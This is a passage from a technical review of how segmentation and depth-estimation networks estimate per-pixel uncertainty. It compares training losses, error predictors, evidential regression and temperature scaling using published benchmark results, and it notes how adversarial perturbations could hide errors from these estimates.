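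They compared the Bayesian network with and without the AvU loss. Other methods in the comparison included an ordinary network, an ensemble of five, and test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over several slightly altered copies of a scan. They also tested five methods for improving calibration: the focal loss (which gives confident predictions less weight in training), a direct penalty on confident outputs, and three forms of label smoothing. Each table cell gives the area under the ROC curve and then the area under the precision-recall curve. The calibration row shows the best of the five methods on each test set.

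| Model | Head and neck, same trial | Head and neck, unfamiliar | Prostate, same clinic | Prostate, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.730 / 0.210 | 0.622 / 0.241 | 0.925 / 0.280 | 0.879 / 0.221 |
| Best calibration method | 0.738 / 0.210 | 0.615 / 0.232 | 0.932 / 0.293 | 0.890 / 0.243 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.729 / 0.208 | 0.627 / 0.249 | 0.927 / 0.288 | 0.886 / 0.249 |
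| Ensemble of five | 0.786 / 0.257 | 0.647 / 0.282 | 0.943 / 0.300 | 0.916 / 0.284 |
| Bayesian | 0.741 / 0.221 | 0.648 / 0.277 | 0.947 / 0.291 | 0.891 / 0.257 |
| Bayesian with AvU loss | 0.761 / 0.251 | 0.658 / 0.301 | 0.957 / 0.305 | 0.906 / 0.262 |

Adding the AvU loss to the Bayesian network increased the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves on all four test sets. The improvements were statistically significant but small, at 0.01 to 0.02 for the ROC curve and 0.005 to 0.03 for the precision-recall curve. The ensemble did better than this network on two of the test sets and worse on the other two, but it has about three times as many parameters, so the main advantage of the AvU loss over an ensemble is a smaller model. None of the calibration methods matched the Bayesian network trained with the AvU loss, and they beat the plain Bayesian network only once across both measures,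 by a very small margin.

The loss did not help the ordinary network. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.014 in either direction, and its calibration error on the unfamiliar prostate scans rose from 0.156 to 0.276. Krishnan and Tickoo, however, had found better calibration when they added the loss to an ordinary classifier. Mody and colleagues suspect that the loss works only on a model that already shows some uncertainty. When they moved the Bayesian layers to the decoder, the loss raised the AUROC on familiar head-and-neck scans from 0.704 to 0.741, still below the original design's 0.761.

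Most of the gain came from lower uncertainty at correct voxels, while uncertainty at wrong voxels stayed about the same, as one would expect from the unequal weights in the soft counts. At a fixed threshold, a clinician would see fewer false alarms but roughly the same share of the errors. Lowering the threshold could then reveal more errors for the same number of false alarms as before, but only at wrong voxels whose uncertainty was already close to the threshold. No practical threshold will reveal a wrong voxel with almost no uncertainty, and an attack can create many such voxels.

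In one scan, a vein appeared as a white blob inside a grey organ. Many of the models showed uncertainty there because the texture differed from the rest of the organ. The network trained with the AvU loss showed none, which was right because the outline was correct. This is an improvement for someone checking outlines. But an attack may also produce unusual texture, and a network that has learned to show no uncertainty at harmless irregularities might show none there either. Mody and colleagues did not test attacked scans, so this is a conjecture.

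The AUROC of the network trained with the AvU loss was 0.10 lower on head-and-neck scans from an unfamiliar patient population than on familiar ones, a drop several times larger than the gain from the loss. Its precision-recall area rose, probably because errors were more common. The weight α that suited the validation scans was also not the best for unfamiliar ones. On the Chinese patients' scans, the AUROC was 0.69 with a weight of 1,000 and 0.66 with 100, but on the unfamiliar prostate scans it was 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.93 with 100, so a developer who had only familiar images could not have known whether to raise or lower the weight.

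### Small errors and larger failures

All these scores depend on which voxels count as wrong. Mody and colleagues count only the larger inaccuracies, which they call "failures", and ignore the smaller ones, which they call "errors". They separate the two by applying morphological opening to the map of wrong voxels, which keeps a wrong region only where a square of 3 × 3 voxels fits inside it within one slice of the scan. This removes any rim of mistakes one or two voxels thick along an organ's edge, so those voxels count as correct in the scores.

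Not counting thin rims of error as failures makes sense for checking outlines, because a clinician has no use for a warning about every edge. But it also lowers the scores of maps that are uncertain along edges, since flagging a thin rim of wrong pixels counts as a false alarm. The focal loss and one form of label smoothing produced such maps, so the definition may explain part of their poor results. An AUROC for failures defined this way is not comparable with one that counts every wrong pixel. The AvU loss, as Mody and colleagues define it, counts every mismatch with the reference label, so training rewards some of the edge uncertainty that lowers these scores.

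### Predicting the error map directly

A network can also learn to output a map of its own errors. *Enhancing Neuro-Oncology Through Self-Assessing Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, 2025) does this for brain tumours by adding one output channel to nnU-Net, a widely used medical segmentation network, and training it on MR scans of 1,248 patients. The new channel learns to predict a smoothed error map. At each training step, a voxel gets the value 1 if the predicted tumour mask disagrees with the reference and 0 if it agrees, and the map is then averaged over blocks of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels. An isolated wrong voxel thus becomes a patch of 27 voxels with a value of about 0.04 each.

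The training loss has three parts:

total loss = segmentation loss + 0.1 × root-mean-square difference + 0.01 × correlation term.

The root-mean-square difference compares the predicted and actual error at each voxel, and the correlation term is meant to make the two maps rise and fall together. The printed formula adds the correlation with a positive sign, which is presumably a misprint, because minimising the loss would then reduce the correlation. The correlation term's weight is so small that the root-mean-square term alone might have produced the reported correlation. Zhou's four training runs used either both terms or neither, so they can't show whether it did.

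The tumour-only model reached a correlation of 0.63 and a root-mean-square difference of 0.032. The extra channel barely affected the segmentation. The Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.909 with it and 0.910 without it. A second model, which also segmented healthy brain structures, had a higher correlation (0.75) but a larger difference (0.047), and was less accurate on tumours. The root-mean-square difference is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even a map of zeros gives a low value when there are few errors.

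A more serious limitation is that both measures, like the loss terms, cover only voxels labelled as tumour in the reference. They show whether uncertainty is high where the model missed tumour, but ignore healthy tissue that the model wrongly marks as tumour. Zhou inspected images from about 50 patients and describes cases where high uncertainty did cover such tissue. These examples are encouraging, but they don't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

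### Predicting the probability of the true class

A training target that only marks each pixel as right or wrong discards information, since a near miss and a complete mistake both count as wrong. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, train a second network, ConfidNet, to predict the probability that the segmentation network gave to the correct class. Unlike entropy, this probability depends on which class the segmentation network favours. For a road pixel, it is 0.98 if the network gives road a probability of 0.98, but at most 0.02 if the network gives pavement 0.98.

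When the correct label is known, this value separates right pixels from wrong ones almost completely. If it is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the prediction is right. If it is below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the prediction is wrong. Between these limits the prediction can be right or wrong, though Corbière and colleagues observed very little overlap in practice.

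The correct label is unknown at test time, so ConfidNet estimates the true-class probability from the image. It passes the trained segmentation network's internal features through five further layers. Training minimises the squared difference between ConfidNet's output and the true-class probability. The original network stays fixed, so its predictions do not change. In a final stage, ConfidNet gets its own copy of the feature encoder, and training adjusts that copy as well.

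On CamVid, a dataset of road scenes, ConfidNet had only a small advantage. Its AUROC was 0.850, against 0.844 for the probability of the predicted class and 0.846 for Monte Carlo dropout. The areas under the precision-recall curve for errors were 0.505, 0.485 and 0.494, respectively. The true-class probability would be an excellent signal, but ConfidNet's estimate of it was only slightly better than the segmentation network's own confidence.

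Training ConfidNet on right-or-wrong labels instead gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.490 on CamVid. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) attributes the finer target's advantage to the extra information it carries when there are very few errors to learn from. A larger ConfidNet would probably not help, since adding layers did not change its performance in classification experiments in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020).

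### Agreement between augmented views

All of these methods need labels, which are expensive to draw for every new setting. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) uses agreement between two predictions as a substitute. The method makes two versions of an unlabelled image with different crops and colours, then segments both. It treats a pixel's prediction as probably right if the pixel gets the same class in both versions, and as probably wrong if it doesn't.

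The network represents each pixel as a list of numbers, called features, and compares them with the average features of each known class. It assigns the pixel to the most similar class, or marks it as uncertain if that similarity is below a threshold, γ. Training on unlabelled images increases agreement between the two versions, but only at pixels whose similarity is above γ. This teaches the network to place the features of pixels it can't segment consistently outside the regions around the known classes. Once trained, it needs to run only once per image.

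Williams and colleagues tested the method on more than 700 labelled images from three driving environments, ranging from dense city to off-road. In the hardest environment, it beat other uncertainty methods by up to 10.7 per cent in area under the ROC curve and 19.2 per cent in area under the precision-recall curve. In one image of a horse on the road, the network, which has no class for horses, segments the animal badly but marks much of it as uncertain.

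These gains are much larger than those from the AvU loss or ConfidNet, probably because the network trained on unlabelled images from the environments where it would be tested. Test-time augmentation, which also uses altered copies but requires no extra training, added almost nothing in Mody and colleagues' experiments.

Agreement is an imperfect stand-in for correctness because a network can make the same mistake twice. If a perturbation still works after cropping and recolouring, the network will assign the same wrong class to both versions, and the method will count the error as correct.

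### The shortage of errors to learn from

A network that fits its training images well makes few mistakes on them, which leaves few examples for methods that learn from labelled errors. Corbière and colleagues tried training their error predictor, ConfidNet, on 10 per cent of the data that they had held back from the main network, but this made the results worse on most datasets. For a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.57 to 0.33. The main network was more than 97 per cent accurate on the held-out digits too, so this much smaller set contained no more errors than the training set.

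Held-out data helped only on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, and only slightly, from 0.737 to 0.739. The network classified 96 per cent of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly, but only 66 per cent of the held-out ones. On CamVid the two approaches were practically equal, at 0.503 and 0.502.

The shortage also affects segmentation, even though every pixel is a training example. Neighbouring pixels usually go wrong for the same reason, so 500 wrong pixels along one kerb are examples of only one kind of error. The errors left after training also tend to be of a particular type. In Zhou's tumour scans, for example, much of the error lay along the tumour boundary. A network trained on such errors may learn only that errors are likely at boundaries, which is of little use if an attack makes the model label the middle of a road as pavement.

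An attack also changes the features the error predictor relies on. ConfidNet's first stage uses the same internal features as the segmentation network, and Zhou's uncertainty channel comes from the same network as the mask. If a perturbation makes the features of a road pixel resemble those of a correctly labelled pavement pixel, the error predictor is likely to report high confidence. The separate encoder in the final version of ConfidNet may reduce this dependence, but it starts as a copy of the original encoder and receives the same altered image.

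Corbière and colleagues propose generating errors artificially, for instance through adversarial training, so that the predictor has more to learn from. Zhou and colleagues' calibration loss for SAM 2 applies a similar idea to adversarially altered images.

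## Training experiments that tie uncertainty to depth errors

A well-trained segmentation network gets few pixels wrong, which leaves few errors for training its uncertainty estimates. Depth estimation provides many more, because almost every predicted distance is slightly off, and the uncertainty can be trained to match the size of the error. However, large errors like those an attacker produces are rare in training.

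### The likelihood loss

In Kendall and Gal's depth model, the distance and the standard deviation, σ, predicted at each pixel describe a Gaussian distribution over the true distance. Training maximises the probability density that this distribution gives to the reference distance, which is the same as minimising its negative logarithm. For an error of *r* metres, and leaving out a constant, this is

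Gaussian loss = *r*²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

A larger σ reduces the first term and increases the second. For a fixed error *r*, with *v* = σ², the derivative of the loss with respect to *v* is (*v* − *r*²)/(2*v*²), which is negative when *v* is below *r*² and positive when it is above. The loss is therefore lowest at σ² = *r*², where the predicted uncertainty σ equals the size of the error.

Suppose a pixel has an error of 0.2 metres and a σ of 0.2 metres, and an attack raises the error to 2 metres without changing σ. The first term of the loss becomes 4/0.08, or 50, and the total loss is about 48. If σ had also risen to 2 metres, the loss would be only about 1.2. This large penalty affects the model only if such pixels occur during training.

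Even a few such pixels in training may not help, because the network computes σ from the image and gives similar values to pixels with similar features. If it can't distinguish the pixels in a group, the best σ² for all of them is the average of their squared errors. If 99 per cent of the group have an error of 0.2 metres and 1 per cent have an error of 2 metres, the best σ is 0.28 metres. This is correct on average, but it doesn't mark the bad pixels, because the network needs some feature that sets them apart to do that.

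If the distribution is a Laplace instead of a Gaussian, with a width *b*, the loss depends on the absolute error:

Laplace loss = |*r*|/*b* + ln *b*.

The loss is lowest when *b* equals |*r*|, or the average absolute error for a group of pixels. (The standard deviation of a Laplace distribution is √2 times *b*.) The attacked pixel would have a loss of 8.4 with *b* at 0.2 metres and 1.7 with *b* at 2 metres. This loss penalises overconfidence much less than the Gaussian loss does, and a few extreme errors influence training less.

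### How a large σ can hold back the depth estimate

The same loss also trains the distance, which causes a known problem. The gradient of the Gaussian loss with respect to the predicted distance is *r*/σ², so a large σ makes it small. If a region is difficult early in training, the network can reduce the loss by raising σ there. The region then contributes little to training the distance, so correctable errors stay large, and the loss keeps σ large as if those errors were noise.

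Seitzer and colleagues proposed a fix in 2022 that multiplies each pixel's loss by σ raised to the power 2β and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and 1 gives the predicted distance the same gradient as ordinary squared error. The table shows the effect on a pixel with a 2-metre error. The last column is the size of the gradient that raises ln σ² when σ is far too low.

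| β | Gradient on distance, σ = 0.2 m | Gradient on distance, σ = 2 m | Gradient on ln σ², σ = 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The repair restores the influence of uncertain pixels on the distance, but it weakens the correction at pixels that are wrong and have low uncertainty, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to find wrong pixels. The correction there shrinks by a factor of 5 when β is 0.5 and 25 when β is 1.

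Another fix is to train the depth and uncertainty outputs separately. Tao, Popović and colleagues (2022), in *3D Lidar Reconstruction with Probabilistic Depth Completion for Robotic Navigation*, used a network that fills in the gaps between sparse laser measurements with the help of a camera image. They found that joint training did not always give the most accurate depth, so they trained the depth output first, froze it, and then trained a separate uncertainty decoder with the Gaussian loss. They accepted a somewhat worse likelihood because the robot needed accurate depth more.

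Their robot also shows why the scale of σ matters. It discards a filled-in distance if the predicted uncertainty is more than twice the uncertainty assumed for the laser. The laser's uncertainty is taken to be 5.2 per cent of the distance, with a minimum of 6 centimetres and a maximum of 20, so the cut-off at 3 metres is about 31 centimetres. If an uncertainty map ranked every pixel correctly but reported a tenth of the true error, the robot would keep nearly every filled-in distance.

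Joint training does not always reduce accuracy. Landgraf combined several uncertainty methods with Depth Anything V2, a depth model pre-trained on a very large image collection, and found that fine-tuning with the Gaussian loss gave reliable uncertainty without reducing accuracy or efficiency. Starting from a model that already predicts depth well may avoid much of the problem, since fewer regions have large errors when σ begins to adapt.

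### Matching differences in error

A likelihood loss compares each pixel's uncertainty with that pixel's error. Xiang and colleagues added a loss that compares pairs of pixels. Their main model divides the range of distances into intervals and predicts a probability for each. The predicted distance is the probability-weighted average, and the uncertainty, *u*, is a learned constant times the entropy of the probabilities.

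Entropy alone is a poor guide to the size of a depth error. A pixel split evenly between 2 and 2.1 metres has the same entropy as one split evenly between 2 and 8 metres. The added loss ties the entropy to actual errors. For a pixel with error *r* and uncertainty *u*, and another pixel in the same shuffled batch with error *r*′ and uncertainty *u*′, it is

ranking loss = max(0, (*r* − *r*′) − (*u* − *u*′)).

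The optimiser treats the errors as constants here, so it cannot reduce the loss by making the depth worse.

The loss requires differences in uncertainty to match differences in error, which is stricter than the matching of rankings that Xiang and colleagues describe. If two pixels have errors of 2 and 0.2 metres and uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.1, their order is right, but the loss is 1.0 because the errors differ by 1.8 and the uncertainties by only 0.8. If the uncertainties differed by more than 1.8, the loss would be positive when the same two pixels appeared in the opposite order. Shuffling puts every pixel once on each side of a comparison, so the total reaches zero only when each pixel's uncertainty equals its error in metres plus a constant shared by all pixels.

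An ablation on the KITTI driving dataset fits this reading. With the full loss, the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.69. Removing the max operation lowered it to 0.51, as expected, since the differences then cancel when summed over a shuffled image and provide no training signal. Replacing the ranking loss with the absolute difference between uncertainty and error gave 0.61. Training uncertainty to match the size of the error as well as its ranking therefore seems to have made the task harder without improving the ranking.

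With the same type of backbone (the part of the network that extracts image features), the model also ordered pixels better than two methods that compare several predictions:

| Method | Spearman, KITTI | Spearman, NYU |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three decoders | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, three runs | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Ranking loss | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The comparison favours the ranking loss, because three predictions are very few for either of the older methods. SLURP, which trains a second network to predict the first one's errors, had correlations of 0.70 and 0.34, slightly above the best ranking-loss models on both datasets. But it needs almost three times as many parameters and takes about twice as long per image.

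Xiang and colleagues conclude that better backbones improve the uncertainty estimates as well as the depth estimates. On the indoor NYU dataset, the correlation rose from 0.25 with the weakest backbone to 0.33 with the strongest. On KITTI it fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67, although the AUROC for large errors rose from 0.86 to 0.91. The stronger backbone apparently helped separate large errors from the rest on KITTI, but didn't help order the small ones.

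### Matching the distribution of errors

In *Learning the Distribution of Errors in Stereo Matching*, Chen, Wang and Mordohai (2023) argue that predicting the exact error at each pixel is unrealistic, because a network that could do it could also correct the error. Their more modest goal is for the uncertainties over many pixels to have the same distribution as the errors. For example, if 5 per cent of the errors are large, 5 per cent of the uncertainties should be large too.

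Their network, SEDNet, works on stereo images, which are two photographs taken side by side. It estimates the disparity at each pixel, meaning how far a point shifts between the two photographs. Nearer points shift more, so disparity can be converted into distance. Training uses the Laplace loss plus a term that compares two histograms, one of the errors and one of the uncertainties:

divergence = Σ *H*(error) ln(*H*(error)/*H*(uncertainty)), summed over the bins.

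This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the histograms are identical. As in the AvU loss, the counts are soft, meaning each pixel's count is split across all the bins, with most of it going to the nearest. The best version had 11 logarithmically spaced bins.

The paper gives the divergence in both directions, and they produce different values. The form above, which Chen and colleagues give for their training loss, takes the errors as the reference. If there are two bins, and the top one holds 5 per cent of the errors but only 0.1 per cent of the uncertainties, the divergence is 0.15 in this form and 0.05 with the histograms exchanged. The training-loss form is therefore better for detecting errors, since it penalises a shortage of high uncertainties more heavily.

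However, the divergence alone doesn't match uncertainty to error at each pixel. If an image has one large error and 99 small ones, an uncertainty map with one high value and 99 low ones matches the error distribution perfectly, even if the high value is in the wrong place. The Laplace loss is needed to place the high values where the errors are.

Chen and colleagues tested the uncertainty with a version of the sparsification curve that adds pixels from the most to the least certain. For each network, the table gives the area under this curve minus the area under the network's oracle curve, which is the lowest possible.

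| Test images | Laplace loss alone | With distribution matching |
|---|---|---|
| SceneFlow, synthetic | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Virtual KITTI 2, moving car, synthetic | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| DrivingStereo, real, after fine-tuning | 24.0 | 23.0 |
| DrivingStereo in varied weather, real, no fine-tuning | 54.2 | 47.6 |

Like AUSE, this gap shrinks when predictions become more accurate, as they did here. But it shrank by a larger proportion than the lowest possible area did, so the ordering probably improved too. The benefit was large on synthetic images and small on real ones. Chen and colleagues chose the best training settings for each method separately, so the table does not isolate the effect of the divergence.

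In the varied-weather test, networks trained only on synthetic scenes were tested on real images with rain, fog and glare. SEDNet's uncertainties matched the order of the errors better there, but for the version in the table they were further from the errors in size. They differed from the errors by 2.3 pixels of disparity on average, against 2.1 for the Laplace loss alone, and the median difference was also larger. A distribution of errors learned from one kind of image may not fit another, and an attack deliberately changes that distribution.

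During training, SEDNet uses a filter to exclude the pixels with the largest errors, for example those more than three standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues found that this improved both outputs, because extreme errors produce large, harmful gradients. One concern for attacked images is that the filter also removes the examples that most resemble the result of an attack.

The other concern is the uncertainty branch, which has only 190 parameters. The main network produces four disparity maps at different resolutions, and the branch computes each pixel's uncertainty solely from the differences between them. This works well when the maps differ at difficult pixels. If a perturbation shifted all four maps by the same amount, the differences, and therefore the uncertainty, would not change.

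### UA-Depth and the choice of error

The losses described so far measure error one pixel at a time. The loss in *UA-Depth* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also includes error in the shape of the surface. The model is for robots that handle glass, metal and other materials on which depth cameras fail. It takes a colour image and the camera's faulty depth map, and uses a frozen copy of Depth Anything V2 to help fill in the missing depth. It then refines the depth and uncertainty together in five rounds, using the uncertainty from each round to decide how much weight the next gives to features from the image and from the depth camera.

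The uncertainty, *U*, learns from an error proxy, *E*, that has two parts. One is the absolute depth error. The other is the gradient error, which compares the change in depth between neighbouring pixels with the true change. The loss is

uncertainty loss = 0.5 *E*/*U*² + 0.2 ln *U*.

The two parts of *E* measure different errors. If the model places a whole cup half a metre too far away, the absolute error is high across the whole cup. The gradient error is high only along the outline and zero inside it, because the predicted surface has the right shape. But absolute error alone gave maps that put too little emphasis on object boundaries.

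As in the ranking loss, the optimiser treats the predicted depth as a constant here. A large *U* therefore cannot weaken depth training, which has its own loss. The two outputs still share most of the network, so training one can affect the other.

Setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives *U* = √(5*E*), so an error a hundred times as large makes *U* only ten times as large. Ranking pixels by *U* gives the same order as ranking them by error, but *U* is not a distance in metres, and Cao and colleagues say its values are not calibrated standard deviations. When they rescaled *U* by a constant chosen on the training datasets, the likelihood improved on seven of eight unfamiliar datasets and worsened on the other.

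They also trained versions with different error proxies and tested them on DREDS, a synthetic dataset with many transparent and reflective objects. They report how far each uncertainty map was from a perfect ordering and how much better it was than a random one. The table combines these two figures into one score, the share of the distance from random to perfect that each map covers. This largely removes the effect of differences in accuracy.

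| Error proxy | Relative error | Root-mean-square error | Pixels off by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Absolute | 72% | 68% | 87% |
| Gradient | 66% | 72% | 81% |
| Absolute and gradient | 71% | 75% | 85% |

The combined proxy is best for root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, and about level with the absolute-error proxy on the other two measures. Cao and colleagues prefer it partly because it has the lowest AUSE on all three measures. However, the model trained with absolute error alone was less accurate, which raises that model's AUSE.

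The squared proxy was hardly better than chance. Cao and colleagues attribute this to a few very large errors at the edges of objects, which dominate the training. A simpler explanation may be that they do not let *U* fall below 0.1. With a squared error, the best *U* is √5 times the error, so any error below about 4.5 centimetres would give the minimum value. The root-mean-square error on these images was about 9 millimetres. If the squared-proxy version had the same minimum, almost all its pixels would have had the same *U*. The result would then be weak evidence about the Gaussian loss in general, which also uses squared errors.

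Using the uncertainty map for refinement can make depth estimates worse. On GraspNet-Trans, a synthetic dataset of transparent objects, feeding the uncertainty back into the network raised the average relative error to 7.0 per cent, from 5.5 per cent for an otherwise identical network that received a constant map. Pixels where the depth camera returned a wrong value, rather than no value, accounted for 77.5 per cent of the difference. Across the eight unfamiliar datasets the feedback helped overall, but it was less effective where the input was plausible but wrong, and adversarial perturbations are designed to produce such input.

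Cao and colleagues also used the map to choose where a robot should grip an object, by lowering the score of grasps centred on uncertain pixels. In simulation, this raised the average precision from 23.1 to 24.0. With a real robot arm in 20 cluttered scenes, the share of successful grasps fell from 77 to 70 per cent, although the confidence interval for the change included zero. A low depth error does not make a point a good place to grip, and in one failure the robot gripped an object off-centre, where the map showed the least uncertainty.

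### Evidential regression

All these losses produce a single uncertainty value, which mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. In 2020 Amini and colleagues introduced deep evidential regression, which is meant to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one run of the network, without an ensemble. They tested it on monocular depth estimation, including on adversarially altered images.

Instead of one Gaussian, the network describes a distribution over possible Gaussians. It outputs four numbers at each pixel: the predicted distance γ, and three positive parameters, ν, α and β. The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, and the mean follows a Gaussian centred on γ with variance σ²/ν. One can think of ν as the number of imaginary observations that support the predicted mean. When α is greater than 1, the two uncertainties are

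aleatoric = β/(α − 1), the expected variance;

epistemic = β/(ν(α − 1)), the variance of the mean.

The epistemic part is a tenth of the aleatoric part when ν is 10, and ten times the aleatoric part when ν is 0.1.

To train the network, one averages over all possible means and variances and maximises the resulting density at the reference distance. The averaged distribution is Student's *t*, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It has centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and squared width β(1 + ν)/(να).

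Meinert and colleagues object that this distribution cannot determine all four numbers. Student's *t* has only three parameters: a centre, a width and a number of degrees of freedom. Since β and ν affect only the width, the network can change one and adjust the other to keep the same fit to the data. The table shows this for α = 3.

| ν | β | Aleatoric (m²) | Epistemic (m²) | Sum (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
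| 10 | 0.0727 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.0073 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.04 |

All three rows give the same probability distribution over distance, so the data can determine the total uncertainty but not how much of it is epistemic. More training images would not change this.

Amini and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, |*r*|(2ν + α), to reduce the predicted evidence wherever the prediction is wrong. The penalty favours some rows of the table over others, but wherever there is any error, it is lowest when ν is as close to zero as possible, and β can shrink to keep the fit unchanged. Training taken to its limit would make all the uncertainty at every such pixel epistemic. In practice, the split depends on the weight of the penalty, the starting values and when training stops.

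The method can still produce useful maps. The penalty depends on the error, so training may well lower ν faster where errors are large. A map of the epistemic term could then rank wrong pixels above right ones, but like the other maps here, it would be a learned indicator of error. Its values would not show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic, and a high value on an attacked image would not prove that the network had detected a difference from its training data.

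### Scale, order and distribution

A two-pixel image shows how differently these objectives score the same map. One pixel has an error of 0.2 metres and the other 2 metres, and only the larger error counts as wrong. The Gaussian column gives the loss averaged over the two pixels, and the ranking column gives the loss summed over both orders of the pair.

| Uncertainty at the small and large error | Gaussian loss | Ranking loss | Divergence between distributions | Pixel AUROC |
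|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m and 2 m (equal to the errors) | 0.04 | 0 | zero | 1 |
| 0.02 m and 0.2 m (ten times too low) | 47.2 | 1.6 | high | 1 |
| 2 m and 0.2 m (exchanged) | 24.5 | 3.6 | zero | 0 |

The divergence is the same for the exchanged map and the perfect one. The Gaussian loss differs between them, but it is lower for the exchanged map, which marks the wrong pixel, than for the map that is ten times too low, which puts the pixels in the right order. Of the three, only the ranking loss orders the two faulty maps as the AUROC does. A low likelihood loss on attacked images would therefore be weak evidence that a depth model's uncertainty marks the errors, and a high loss could come from a map that still ranks them correctly.

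## What benchmark studies show about calibration per pixel

Benchmark studies run existing models on the same images, often including images from places or weather missing from the training data. They mostly measure calibration, which shows whether a user can trust a stated confidence of 90 per cent. Fewer also test whether the uncertain pixels are the wrong ones.

### Street scenes in other cities and bad weather

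The first studies of how recent segmentation networks handle unfamiliar images measured only accuracy. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) also measured calibration and error detection. Its networks had trained on Cityscapes, which shows European cities by day in mostly good weather. The two unfamiliar test sets were IDD, with street scenes from India, and ACDC, with scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night. Some of the networks used ResNet, an older convolutional design. Most of the newer ones were transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of an image.

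The table shows four of the networks. The accuracy measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the reference assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. mIoU is the average over the classes.

| Network | mIoU: Cityscapes / IDD / ACDC | ECE: Cityscapes / IDD / ACDC |
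|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT version) | 76 / 57 / 47 | 0.007 / 0.052 / 0.196 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 82 / 66 / 61 | 0.008 / 0.053 / 0.201 |
| Segmenter | 76 / 62 / 63 | 0.008 / 0.041 / 0.186 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 81 / 62 / 59 | 0.019 / 0.065 / 0.214 |

All four are well calibrated on Cityscapes, but in bad weather their confidence is off by about 20 percentage points on average. The newer networks are much more accurate than the ResNet on ACDC but no better calibrated. Calibration error on ACDC across all the networks in the study is about 40 times the lowest error any network achieved on Cityscapes.

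Segmenter has almost the same mIoU on IDD and ACDC, but its ECE is more than four times as high on ACDC. This may be because mIoU weights every class equally while ECE weights every pixel equally, so errors over large areas such as road or sky would affect ECE much more.

De Jorge and colleagues measured error detection by scoring each network's ranking of its pixels on a scale from random to perfect. The ResNet networks detected their errors best on Cityscapes, but the newer networks did so on ACDC. Mask2Former, which predicts a set of object masks and derives the pixel classes from them, was instead significantly better than the others on Cityscapes and significantly worse on ACDC. A developer who chose a network by how well its uncertainty detects errors on clean images could therefore end up with a poor one for fog or night.

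### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the usual remedy for poor calibration, divides the class scores *z* at every pixel by one number, the temperature *T*:

confidence = largest value of softmax(*z*/*T*).

A temperature *T* above 1 lowers the confidences, and a temperature below 1 raises them. Researchers choose *T* by minimising cross-entropy on labelled images held out from training. The predicted classes stay the same, because dividing all the scores at a pixel by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest.

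With two classes, the confidence depends only on *d*, the gap between the higher score and the lower one:

confidence = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)).

This rises with *d* at any temperature, which is why no global temperature can reorder the pixels of a two-class model.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change the order of pixels by confidence. This happens only because of how the scores of the losing classes compare, regardless of which pixels are wrong. For example, at *T* = 1 a pixel with scores of 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.79, and one with scores of 1.2, 0 and −6 has a confidence of 0.77. At *T* = 2 the confidences are 0.58 and 0.63, so the first pixel becomes the less certain one.

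*Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2020) lets the temperature vary from pixel to pixel. A small network takes the image and the class scores and outputs a temperature for each location. This can change how pixels rank by confidence, even with two classes. If two pixels have gaps of 2 and 3 between their two class scores, their confidences without scaling are 0.88 and 0.95. With temperatures of 1 and 3, they become 0.88 and 0.73.

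The table gives the ECE that Ding and colleagues measured on images similar to the training data. The boundary columns cover pixels within two pixels of an edge between labels.

| Images | Whole regions: unscaled / global / local | Boundaries: unscaled / global / local |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, everyday photographs | 0.124 / 0.125 / 0.100 | 0.244 / 0.157 / 0.134 |
| CamVid, road scenes | 0.078 / 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.228 / 0.127 / 0.118 |
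| LPBA40, brain MR scans | 0.056 / 0.014 / 0.009 | 0.145 / 0.087 / 0.070 |

On CamVid, a single global temperature provides nearly all of the improvement in calibration. On COCO, it reduces calibration error at boundaries by about a third but doesn't reduce it over whole regions, so it probably makes calibration worse inside objects. Local temperature scaling can treat edges and interiors differently, and on COCO it improves calibration in both.

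However, local scaling does not always improve calibration at boundaries. When Ding and colleagues applied it to a CamVid network trained with the focal loss, ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.031 over whole regions but rose from 0.087 to 0.111 at boundaries.

### A temperature fitted on clean images

A temperature fitted on clean images corrects confidence only for the relationship between score gap and accuracy in those images. Suppose that, in a two-class model, pixels with a score gap of 3 are classified correctly 88 per cent of the time on clean images. Their unscaled confidence is 0.95, and *T* = 1.5 lowers it to the correct 0.88. If pixels with the same gap are right only 62 per cent of the time in fog, their scaled confidence is still 0.88, which is 26 points too high. Correcting it would take a temperature of about 6, which can't be determined from the clean images.

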